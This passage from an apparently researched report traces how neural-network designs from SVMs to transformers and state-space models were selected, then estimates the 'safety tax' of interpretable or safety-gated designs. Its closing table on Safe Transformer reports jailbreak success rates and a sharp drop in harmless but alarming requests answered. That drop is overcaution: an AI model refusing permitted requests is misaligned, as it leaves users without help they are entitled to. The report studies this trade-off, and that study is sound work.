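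Experiments in the 1990s with networks of many layers gave discouraging results. The smooth curve in the example above has a slope of at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the signal by that slope at every layer. After ten layers, ignoring the weights, the signal is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed this *vanishing gradient* in 1991. Recurrent networks have the same problem over time. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, a word 100 steps back has only about 0.00003 of its original effect on learning.

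Meanwhile, engineers had a convenient alternative, the *support vector machine*, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1990s. It separates two classes with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the nearest examples of the two classes measure 2 and 6, the boundary goes at 4, whereas the perceptron rule could stop anywhere between 2 and 6.

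The method handles curved boundaries by adding combinations of the inputs as new inputs. The exclusive-or function, which a single-layer perceptron could not compute, becomes easy once the product of the two inputs is added as a third. A picture of 784 pixels has 307,720 such products, counting squares, but a mathematical shortcut called a *kernel* avoids computing them. The program multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel, adds up the results, adds 1 and squares the total. This gives the same comparison as listing all the products would.

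A support vector machine has a single best solution, so two engineers with the same data and settings get the same answer. A neural network's result depends on its random starting weights, its number of units and several other choices. Vapnik's theory also linked the width of the gap between the classes to the likely error on new data. In a 1998 comparison on the standard test of handwritten digits, a support vector machine matched the best single network at 0.8% error, and by 2002 an improved version had reached 0.56%. Other popular methods combined many small decision trees. In 2003, Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft recalled that the organisers of the field's leading conference had found that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

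Theory mattered more here than in the speech contests, because it was part of the appeal of support vector machines. But the methods also scored as well as neural networks and took less skill to use, so even engineers who ignored the theory had reason to switch.

### Convolutional networks and the cheque readers

One kind of network, the *convolutional* network, kept its commercial users. Yann LeCun, also at Bell Laboratories, built these networks, which move a small filter across an image and apply the same weights at every position. Kunihiko Fukushima had used a similar arrangement in a 1980 model based on studies of the visual cortex. Reusing weights also leaves far fewer values to learn. The first layer of LeNet-5, LeCun's best-known network, had 122,304 connections but only 156 separate weights and thresholds.

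Banks used these networks to read the amounts on cheques, and by the late 1990s the systems read more than 10% of all cheques in the United States. In 2003, Simard's group used a convolutional network to reduce the error on the digit test to 0.4%, lower than that of the support vector machines. Digit reading suited these networks because the images were small, labelled examples were plentiful and banks would pay for accuracy. For most other tasks, engineers had too few labelled examples or too little computing power to train a large network.

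### Pretraining, a useful step that became unnecessary

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way around the vanishing gradient. They trained the first layer by itself to model unlabelled images, then trained a second layer to model the first layer's activity, and so on. Each layer was a simplified Boltzmann machine with no connections between units in the same layer, which made it much faster to train. Finally they adjusted all the layers together, starting from weights that were already useful. In another 2006 paper, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used backpropagation for this last stage. A small Canadian research programme, begun in 2004 under Hinton's direction, supported the work while the subject was unfashionable.

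Layer-by-layer *pretraining* helped bring neural networks back into speech recognition. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft put a pretrained deep network inside a hidden Markov model to replace the part that matched sounds to states. The word error rate on a test of telephone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

By then, researchers were already finding that they could do without pretraining. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland reported in 2010 that plain backpropagation on a graphics chip reached 0.35% error on the handwritten digits. Their network had six layers and 12 million weights, and they kept it supplied with slightly distorted copies of the training images. Others replaced the smooth curve with a *rectified* unit, which outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so the signal doesn't shrink in the same way. Once direct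 training worked, few engineers with enough labelled data bothered with the extra stage. Better units, more data and faster chips solved the same problem with less effort, though nobody had shown that pretraining was mistaken.

### ImageNet, 2012

The ImageNet contest gave entrants 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph and made an error if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, that had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2% with the established method, in which people designed the measurements to take from each image and a program learned only how to weigh them. That method had barely improved since 2011, when the winner's error rate was 25.8%.

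AlexNet's score came from averaging several networks, two of which had trained on additional labelled images. Five networks trained only on the contest's data still got the error rate down to 16.4%. The design was recognisably LeCun's, with about 60 million weights instead of 60,000. Krizhevsky trained it in five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, made for computer games. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, which limited the size of the network and meant he had to split it between them. The team also used rectified units and *dropout*, which switches off half of certain layers' units at random during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

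The amount of data changed which methods were practical. A kernel method may have to compare every training example with every other, which means 1.8 billion pairs for the 60,000 digits and 720 billion for 1.2 million photographs. Backpropagation goes through the examples a few at a time, so the computation for each pass grows only in proportion to their number.

Hardware made a still bigger difference. AlexNet had 650,000 units, and training it took about 4 billion arithmetic steps per image, repeated about 90 times for each of 1.2 million images. A 1970 computer performing 100,000 steps a second would have needed more than 100,000 years. Marvin Minsky said in 1981 that a network that could learn to imagine things might take "thousands or millions of neurons", more than he could afford.

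Few people had foreseen that graphics cards made for video games would supply the computing power. In 1987, according to Olazaran, Sejnowski estimated that simulating the brain would take at least 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that this would cost 3 million dollars by about 2015. He expected it to require a new technology, perhaps optical computing. In 2015, about 160 gaming cards, at roughly 1,000 dollars each, could perform that many operations a second.

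### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

Recurrent networks were used mainly for language. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had reduced the vanishing gradient problem with *long short-term memory* (LSTM), which carries information forward by addition and learns when to store or erase it. Google moved its translation service to LSTM networks in 2016. But these networks must finish processing one word before starting the next, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle.

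In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrence. Their *transformer* uses *attention*, which passes information directly between words. The network computes a query for each word, and a key and a value for every word it may use. It scores each key against the query, then averages the values, giving more weight to those with higher scores. If two earlier words score 2 and 0, they get weights of 88% and 12%, because the weights are proportional to e² (about 7.4) and e⁰ (1). A model that learns to predict text may use only earlier words, but the whole text is known during training, so the chip can make the predictions for every position at once.

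A six-layer recurrent network needs about 1,005 successive steps to process a 1,000-word text, if each layer takes one step per word and the layers can work at the same time. A six-layer transformer needs six steps, one per layer. Each of these steps involves more work, since attention compares up to a million pairs of words in every layer, but a graphics chip can make the comparisons in parallel. Backpropagation roughly doubles the number of steps for both.

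Vaswani and colleagues' smaller model scored 27.3 on a standard English-to-German test that measures overlap with human translations. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 and used about seven times as much arithmetic in training. Even with unlimited training time, engineers would have had reason to choose the transformer, because it made better use of long passages. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared transformers and LSTMs with equal numbers of weights. The two predicted the first words of a passage about equally well, but the LSTMs stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformers continued to benefit from earlier text.

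The recurrent design resembled a human reader more closely, because it took in one word at a time and kept only a limited summary of what came before. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) observes in *More than MACs* that AI began with ideas from biology but many of its recent advances have no clear biological parallel. He attributes the success of language models largely to training methods that ran well on parallel hardware, which is known as winning the "hardware lottery".

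### Recurrence in a form that suits the chips

Transformers lose their speed advantage when they generate text, because each new word depends on the one before. They also have to store the keys and values of all the earlier text. A model with 32 layers, and 4,096 two-byte numbers for each key and each value, stores about half a megabyte per token, or 52 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Olin-Ammentorp gives the main memory of an H100, a widely used AI chip, as 80 gigabytes. Many newer models share keys and values to reduce the storage needed, but the total still grows with the length of the text.

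*State-space models* go back to a memory of fixed size. In the simplest form, each step multiplies the old state by one number and adds another. Because each step does nothing else, a chip can merge successive steps into one. Suppose the first step halves the state and adds 4, and the second halves it and adds 6. Together they quarter the state and add 8. The chip can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the results in the same way. Ten such rounds cover 1,000 words, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An ordinary recurrent network can't merge steps this way because it also applies a nonlinear function to the state at every step.

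| Six-layer design | Successive steps to process a 1,000-word training text | Memory of earlier text while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | About 1,005 | Fixed |
| Transformer | 6 | Grows with the text |
| State-space model | About 60 | Fixed |

Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) let the current word determine what the state kept and discarded. Gu and Dao also wrote software that held the state in the chip's small, fast memory, because the method would otherwise have been slow. Mamba generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size. But a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text, and state-space models did worse than transformers at copying passages or finding a number in a list.

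Hybrids keep a few attention layers for such tasks. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a hybrid and a transformer, each with 8 billion weights, on the same data. The hybrid, which used attention in only 7% of its layers, beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and the researchers predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in 2025, has nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. The Chinese company Alibaba used a related mixture in Qwen3.5, released in February 2026.

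MiniMax, another Chinese company, built its M1 model as a hybrid, with a form of fixed-memory attention in most layers, but went back to full attention for M2 in October 2025. Its engineers explained that the hybrid design needed less computation but had shown weaknesses in complex reasoning that common benchmarks missed, and that the software for running it was less mature.

### A theorem that did not stop the transformer

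In 2020 Michael Hahn, then at Stanford, proved a limit on transformers much like the one that had hurt the perceptron's reputation. He showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose attention picks out single positions, cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) for inputs of every length. For the softer attention that real models use, he showed that the influence of any one input shrinks as the text gets longer. A recurrent network can compute parity with one bit of memory, which it flips each time it receives a 1.

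Engineers kept building larger transformers. They had little reason to stop, because the proof concerned inputs of unlimited length and the models were leading on tests of real text. A transformer can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, which then become part of its input. The spread of transformers is firmer evidence for engineering selection than the rise of statistical speech recognition, because transformers became the standard design despite a proven limit.

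Theory did help researchers build neural networks. Backpropagation is an application of the chain rule from calculus, and Hochreiter's analysis of the vanishing gradient led to LSTM. But theory was a poor guide to which designs would work at scale. Liu quotes researchers who describe months of trial and error behind both the transformer and the *residual network* of 2015. The residual network adds each layer's input to its output, which made it possible to train networks with more than 100 layers. Liu concludes that ideas follow computing power, because researchers need it even to find out which ideas are good.

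Hardware and data determined which designs engineers could test at full scale, and engineers then chose among those designs by their test scores. Cireşan's result shows that faster chips and more training images could make an old method succeed with few other changes, but Kaplan's comparison shows that architecture still mattered when networks were the same size. Engineers brought recurrence back mainly because of the memory and computation needed to store and search long texts, not because of Hahn's proof.

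## Competing explanations of which designs survive

Engineers preferred Harpy because it made fewer errors with less computation, and they preferred transformers partly because transformers suited graphics chips. AI researchers and sociologists have looked for a single explanation for such cases. The best known is the growth of computing power. Others are the match between an idea and the available hardware, the influence of rival research communities, and advances in theory.

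### The bitter lesson

General methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, according to Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He starts from the falling cost of computation, which researchers tend to ignore because it changes little within one project. The rest of the argument has four steps:

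1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program.
2. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. A rival approach breaks through by applying far more computation to search or learning.

Suppose hand-written knowledge is worth as much to a program as ten times the computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months at the same price, a general method makes up that difference in about five years. After 20 years it has about 10,000 times the computing power it started with. This assumes the general method keeps improving with more computation and nobody combines the two approaches. Sutton accepts that researchers could combine them but says they rarely do in practice, because working on one takes time away from the other and complicated programs are harder to scale up.

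Chess strongly supports Sutton's argument. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search and learning from self-play brought similar success in Go about 20 years later. Computer vision supports the argument less clearly because, as Sutton notes, modern networks have discarded hand-designed features but retain convolution, which is also built-in knowledge.

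Sutton's speech example gets DARPA's 1970s competition wrong. He writes that it was won by statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which "did much more computation". The 1976 winner, Harpy, relied on hand-written knowledge, had dropped Dragon's transition probabilities and needed only a third of Hearsay-II's computation. Sutton's description fits the 1987 and 1988 tests much better, where hidden Markov models did beat rule-based systems.

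Harpy's victory still supports part of Sutton's argument, because he names search as one of the two methods that scale. But both systems contained human knowledge, so the contest can't show that such knowledge made the other system lose.

### Sutton's view of language models

Sutton doubts that *The Bitter Lesson* is a reason to make large language models bigger, though their supporters often cite it as one. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of building in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects them to reach the limits of the internet's text and be surpassed by systems that learn from the results of their own actions.

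Patel thought such learning could start from a language model, and cited the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules than to finding out how the physical world behaves. He added that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad". "Always" is too strong, since symbolic planners still start from human-written descriptions of actions, more than 50 years after STRIPS.

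By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview, he also called training on synthetic data "a big mistake". His former student Javed explained that people have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers have to correct the simulator whenever it differs from real driving. He said an agent should instead learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

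Sutton could say his lesson was confirmed whether language models keep succeeding or are replaced, because he could credit their success to their use of computation or blame their replacement on their reliance on human text. The lesson is testable only if he says in advance which feature of a design will matter more and by when. Newer language models did far better than older ones in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, so the ceiling he expects had not yet appeared there.

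### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers have to run an idea to find out how good it is, and how well it runs depends on hardware and software that other people designed, usually for other purposes. A good idea that runs badly can therefore look like a failure and go unexplored for years.

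Suppose a new design needs only a third of the arithmetic of a transformer, but it runs a chip at 10% of its top speed while the transformer runs it at 50%. The new design would take about 1.7 times as long to train, and anyone comparing training times would reject it.

Hooker's main example is neural networks, which went decades without suitable chips. Another is the capsule network, a more recent design for recognising objects, which ran poorly on chips built for ordinary networks. Software can have a similar effect, as when the languages Lisp and Prolog made symbolic programs easier to write. It is difficult to show that the losing idea was as good as the winner, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model what would have happened with other hardware.

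Specialised chips have made this concern more pressing. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog on computer design, modern chips focus on the commercially valuable operations of deep networks, especially multiplying large matrices. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) warns that chips designed around transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one word after another. A new chip takes two to three years to develop, while methods change within weeks or months, so engineers have to design chips for the methods they already know. Yazdanbakhsh also sees a benefit in this focus, because it speeds up progress on methods that run well today.

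Existing software can also keep new hardware from succeeding. Yazdanbakhsh describes EPIC, a 1990s processor design that relied on the compiler to find operations that could run at the same time. It needed a new instruction set, which disrupted the large stock of software written for ordinary processors, and it failed commercially. Some compilers weren't ready for it either, so the case doesn't show how much existing software contributed to the failure.

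Researchers can sometimes improve a design's chances of survival. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which also creates a market for the hardware. Gu and Dao did something similar for existing chips with their Mamba software. But immature software was one reason MiniMax gave up its hybrid design, so lock-in hinders new designs even when it doesn't block them completely.

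### Rival communities

In their 2018 article *Neurons Spike Back*, the French sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières explain the same history as a struggle between two communities over what counts as intelligence. Symbolic researchers gave a machine rules and had it deduce answers, while connectionists gave it inputs with their correct answers and had it work out the rule. The sociologists therefore call the connectionist system an "inductive machine". Each community also had its own idea of a good problem. Proving a theorem demonstrates explicit reasoning, while recognising a photograph suits a machine that can learn from many examples.

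On this account, there is no neutral definition of intelligence for deciding between the two communities. The dominant community influences which problems seem important, who gets hired and what funders support, so a design can lose before anyone tests it fairly. Olazaran reached a similar conclusion in a study of the perceptron dispute.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe a related "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt goals without good justification. They attribute the long neglect of deep learning partly to gatekeeping against unpopular research while industry was investing heavily in expert systems, which are programs built on rules gathered from experts.

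There is good evidence of gatekeeping in some periods, such as around 2003, when "neural networks" in a title hurt a paper's chances. But the community account does not easily explain Harpy and Hearsay-II, which came from the same laboratory, or Carnegie-Mellon's rapid move to hidden Markov models after other groups' systems had beaten its own. Rival communities seem to matter most when they have no test that both accept.

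### Theory as a source of designs

Theory may deserve more credit than it gets in any of these explanations. Backpropagation, the training procedure for hidden Markov models and the planners' heuristic of ignoring deletions all rest on mathematics. More computing power would have done little for Rosen's group at SRI while it had no general way to train a second layer. Sutton partly agrees. He told Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation.

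Theory's influence on AI has varied over time. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) compares three approaches. Symbolic programs were easy to trace but failed outside narrow settings. In classical statistical learning, theory guided progress because the models were simple enough to analyse. Deep learning advanced mainly by repeated testing, with limited understanding of why it worked. Nguyen attributes this reliance on testing to an unusually close link between measuring and building, since researchers can train a system directly on a measure of its performance. Medical researchers cannot keep adjusting a drug on patients in the same way.

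Theory has still had practical uses in deep learning. Nguyen cites studies of infinitely wide networks, which help engineers predict the best learning rate for a larger model from experiments on smaller ones. He also thinks testing's current dominance over theory may not last. His claim that symbolic AI left little room for large-scale benchmarking is less convincing for planning, where regular competitions helped heuristic search displace older methods.

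Theory often supplied new methods, but there is little evidence that a theorem led engineers to abandon any of the designs discussed here.

### Five designs compared

The table covers five designs that served both as engineering and as models of the mind.

| Design and period | Event before engineers left | Theory | Score | Cost | Hardware | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, mid-1960s | Groups failed to train a second layer | Minsky and Papert's theorems came later | No shared test | Each year's work achieved less | Limited large networks more than small ones | Army contract ended; ARPA favoured symbolic AI |
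| Hearsay-II blackboard, 1976 | Harpy won; ARPA's programme ended | No part | 9% error, against 5% | Three times Harpy's computation | Favoured neither system | Five-year programme was over |
| Production systems, late 1980s | Rules became harder to maintain | No part | XCON still satisfactory | About half the rules changed every year | Cheap computers helped | DEC reported large savings |
| Partial-order planners, 1990s | Graphplan and heuristic search did better | Helped the winners; explained the loss in 2021 | Solved fewer problems | More time on each partial plan | No clear part | No clear part |
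| Recurrent networks, from 2017 | Transformers beat Google's translation system | A 2020 theorem favoured recurrence | 24.6, against 27.3 | About seven times the training arithmetic | Left graphics chips partly idle | Companies could pay for large models |

Cost contributed in all five cases, though in different forms. DEC paid people to revise rules, while Google's expense was computation. A shared score mattered in three cases. Hardware clearly favoured the winner only when transformers replaced recurrent networks, and it doesn't fully explain that change because transformers also made better use of long passages.

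Sutton's explanation fits production systems best, because people had to write and maintain the rules by hand. It also fits the success of heuristic search, but partial-order planners were general search programs too, so human knowledge can't explain why they lost. In the 1960s, funders and researchers moved from the perceptron, a learning method, to hand-written symbolic programs. Sutton could call that a short-term success for human knowledge, but it lasted more than 40 years.

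Sutton and Hooker mostly explain why one design scores better or costs less than another, so their explanations are compatible with engineering selection. The community account is a stronger rival because, in that account, the judges' prior commitments can decide which design survives. It best fits the perceptron, the only one of the five designs to lose support before researchers had a common test or a paying customer.

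### Limits of the evidence

Five cases are too few to separate the causes. Each of the five factors in the table can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, but the table has only five rows. The cases aren't independent either. ARPA funded several of the groups, Carnegie-Mellon appears repeatedly, and the same people often worked on more than one design.

This report covers these five designs because they became well known and then lost ground. A fairer sample would also include designs that engineers kept, such as convolution and the STRIPS description of actions, and designs that failed before anyone outside the laboratory heard of them. Hindsight also makes it easier to identify the winner's strengths. In 1985, few speech researchers would have predicted that suitability for automatic retraining would decide which design succeeded next.

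Between 1990 and 2012, chips became faster, labelled datasets grew, companies replaced government as the main sponsors, and researchers improved the units inside neural networks. AlexNet benefited from all of these changes, so we can't tell from its win in the 2012 ImageNet competition how much each one contributed.

Scores are also limited evidence. Nguyen describes the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in the choice of test tasks can change which method ranks first. A design may therefore lose because of the test its contemporaries happened to use, as Hearsay-II perhaps did.

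Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative, such as Kaplan's comparison of transformers and recurrent networks of equal size. Similar tests of Hearsay-II and partial-order planning could show whether these designs were inferior or only came at the wrong time, but they couldn't show what funders would have done had they known.

Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

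### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction for a new design | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter lesson | It will win if it improves with more computation and needs little human input | Hand-written knowledge keeps its lead on a task while computing power grows a thousandfold |
| Hardware lottery | It will lose if it runs badly on existing chips, even if it is better in other ways | Engineers adopt it widely despite poor use of their chips, or it still loses with suitable chips and software |
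| Rival communities | It will struggle if it comes from outside the dominant group, even with good results | Leading laboratories adopt an outsider's design soon after one strong result |
| Theory | It will succeed once a new method removes a known obstacle, and fail if someone proves a serious limit | It spreads despite the proof, or succeeds through computing power alone |

Carnegie-Mellon's move to hidden Markov models counts against a strict version of the community account. Transformers kept spreading after Hahn proved a limit on what they can compute. This counts against the idea that a proven limit makes engineers abandon a design, although this limit hardly affected ordinary uses.

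Sutton's new company may provide another test. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas.

A network that updates all its weights after a single new example tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton and Javed want each weight to have its own learned step size, so that most weights hardly move. They would also use a method called continual backpropagation, which keeps adding units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety in the network's random starting weights. Javed told Sequoia Capital that engineers could not simply add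 these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch. A company that has already paid to train a large model therefore has a financial reason to delay adopting them.

Hardware is an obstacle too. Oak Lab is aiming for a trillion weights, and Javed concedes that storing that many in current memory would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, 金 (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Sutton blames conventional computers for wasting energy by moving data between memory and processor. He wants parallel hardware that leaves the data in place. His view is close to Hooker's argument, although in his essay he treated computing power as a general resource that gets cheaper.

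In the same interview, Sutton predicted that within eight years the industry would accept learning from experience as widely as it now accepts language models. If that happens by 2034 on ordinary graphics chips, it will support the bitter lesson and weaken the case for hardware lock-in. If it happens only after someone builds new chips, it will again be hard to tell whether computing power or hardware fit explains the result. Companies may also absorb learning from experience into language models, much as later planners absorbed the methods of the General Problem Solver. Javed says the programming company Cursor already updates the weights of its code-completion model from large batches of user data.

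## What safety-motivated designs cost and which have been adopted

Harpy beat Hearsay-II partly because it needed a third of the computation. A safety-motivated architecture is one chosen because it makes a system easier to understand, predict or oversee. It usually starts with a disadvantage like Hearsay-II's, because its designers accept a restriction that their competitors do not. Researchers call this disadvantage the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. If engineering selection decides which designs survive, we would expect companies to adopt safer designs when the tax is small or negative and ignore them when it is large.

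### Measuring the safety tax

Researchers can measure the disadvantage of a safer design in two ways. They can give it and a standard design the same amount of computation and see how much performance the safer one loses, or they can fix the performance and see how many times as much computation the safer one needs to reach it, a multiple written here as *k*. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how performance grows with computation. For example, if a test score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in computation, a design that loses 4 points needs 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as much computation to make up the difference.

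The multiple also implies a delay, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Among models built with the same recipe, capability rose 0.168 units each time training computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). At the frontier, capability for a fixed amount of computation rose about 0.297 units a year. Getting that much improvement from computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much. Efficiency therefore improves about sixfold a year, and a safer design on the same budget reaches today's standard after

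delay in years = ln *k* / ln 6

| Multiple *k* | Delay if efficiency doubles each year | Delay at sixfold a year | Delay at fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Sixfold is only a central estimate. Ho and colleagues' estimates across three families of models ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

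On their scale, GPT-5, a leading model, scored 2.65. A multiple of *k* = 2 would lower that to about 2.53, close to OpenAI's earlier o3. With *k* = 10 it would drop to about 2.26, roughly the level of o1, and with *k* = 100 to about 1.88, between the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company might accept the loss at *k* = 2, but it would struggle to sell a model with the loss at *k* = 100.

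The delay formula assumes that the safer design benefits from every improvement in efficiency. Even then it never catches up, because the ordinary design keeps improving too. If the safer design benefits less, it falls further behind. Suppose ordinary models become six times as efficient each year and the safer design only 2.45 times (the square root of 6). Starting from *k* = 10, the safer design takes 2.6 years to reach today's standard instead of 1.3, and by then *k* has grown to 100.

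### Transformers with most of their weights removed

A design from OpenAI has the largest measured overhead. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated computations, so it is hard to say what any one unit does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

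The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do each one. These parts, or *circuits*, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that type to the end of the string.

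Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a model's mistake. The model tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close one bracket where it needed two. The model made this mistake, and ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness. Safety researchers hope for this kind of benefit, though each of the three circuits the team examined closely took about a day of a researcher's work.

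This sparse design needs 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At gains of sixfold a year, that is a delay of 2.6 to 3.9 years, and the real delay would probably be longer because this design is unlikely to share fully in other models' gains. An H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere, and scattered nonzero weights mostly can't use the fast units. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but that sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency because a chip needs extra wiring to send each weight to its own destination. This disadvantage is harder to escape than the usual hardware lottery, since new chips would not fully remove it.

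Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They suggest using sparse models to learn what to look for in ordinary ones, and they trained "bridges" that translate between the two. Other researchers have since adopted the design for research. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a July 2026 paper, studies OpenAI's sparse coding model and finds that people can explain a far larger share of its individual weights than of an ordinary model's. According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a year after the original work researchers still had trouble keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly the size of AlexNet.

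### Language models built around readable concepts

A less demanding approach makes only one stage of the network readable. In a *concept bottleneck*, the network first identifies which human-readable concepts apply, then computes its output from those concepts. A strict bottleneck loses any information that the list of concepts doesn't cover. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes designs that address this by adding a second, unlabelled path. The network then has to be trained not to send everything through that path.

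Guide Labs built a language model of this kind with 8 billion weights and released it in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Just before the model chooses a word, its internal state is a sum of labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The last step only multiplies and adds, so each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. If "olive" scores 6, with 4 from the cuisine concept, 1.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder, an engineer who removes the cuisine concept just before the last step knows beforehand that the score will fall to 2.

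In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs proposed that this kind of control could replace thousands of safety training examples. But the guarantee is limited. On the developers' measure, concepts accounted for about 88% of the model's predictions, and that includes unlabelled concepts. The part of the network that decides which concepts to switch on is also an ordinary opaque transformer, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to have made all of it understandable.

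The concept stage makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. On seven standard tests, the model averaged 51.6%, against 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. These scores can't be used to calculate *k*, because the other three models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation and differ in their data and design. For instance, Steerling-8B is a text-diffusion model, while the others generate text one word at a time.

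Madsen and colleagues' better evidence comes from smaller models trained with and without the concept stage, over a thousandfold range of computation. They report that the stage adds a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. This is encouraging, but the 8-billion-weight model did slightly worse than expected from the smaller models' results, and the comparison counts the computation used for training but not the work of labelling a trillion tokens. The developers also ran all these tests themselves.

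There is little sign of wide adoption yet, as expected within months of a first release. *From Found to Designed*, a July 2026 position paper that favours such models, observes that language-model researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as a design principle.

### A single bit for safety

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety switch into a language model. The researchers inserted a narrow stage halfway through the layers of a small Llama model with a billion weights. One bit in that stage is 1 if the model classifies a request as safe and 0 if it does not. The researchers first trained this stage to classify 36,000 requests. Then they trained the later layers on 9,000 harmless requests, each paired once with a helpful answer and a bit of 1, and once with a refusal and a bit of 0. Because the request was the same both times, the model could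 learn which response to give only from the bit.

The table compares the result with the original model and with a model that the researchers trained on the same helpful answers without the added bit. The last two rows give scores with the bit set to 1.

| Measure | Original | Same answers, no bit | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that drew a harmful answer | 24.1% | 16.6% | 2.2% |
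| Harmful requests refused | 42.0% | 55.0% | 99.5% |
| Harmless but alarming requests answered | 94.8% | 84.8% | 32.8% |
| General knowledge | 46.2% | 45.6% | 41.7% |
| School mathematics | 36.1% | 33.6% | 24.0% |

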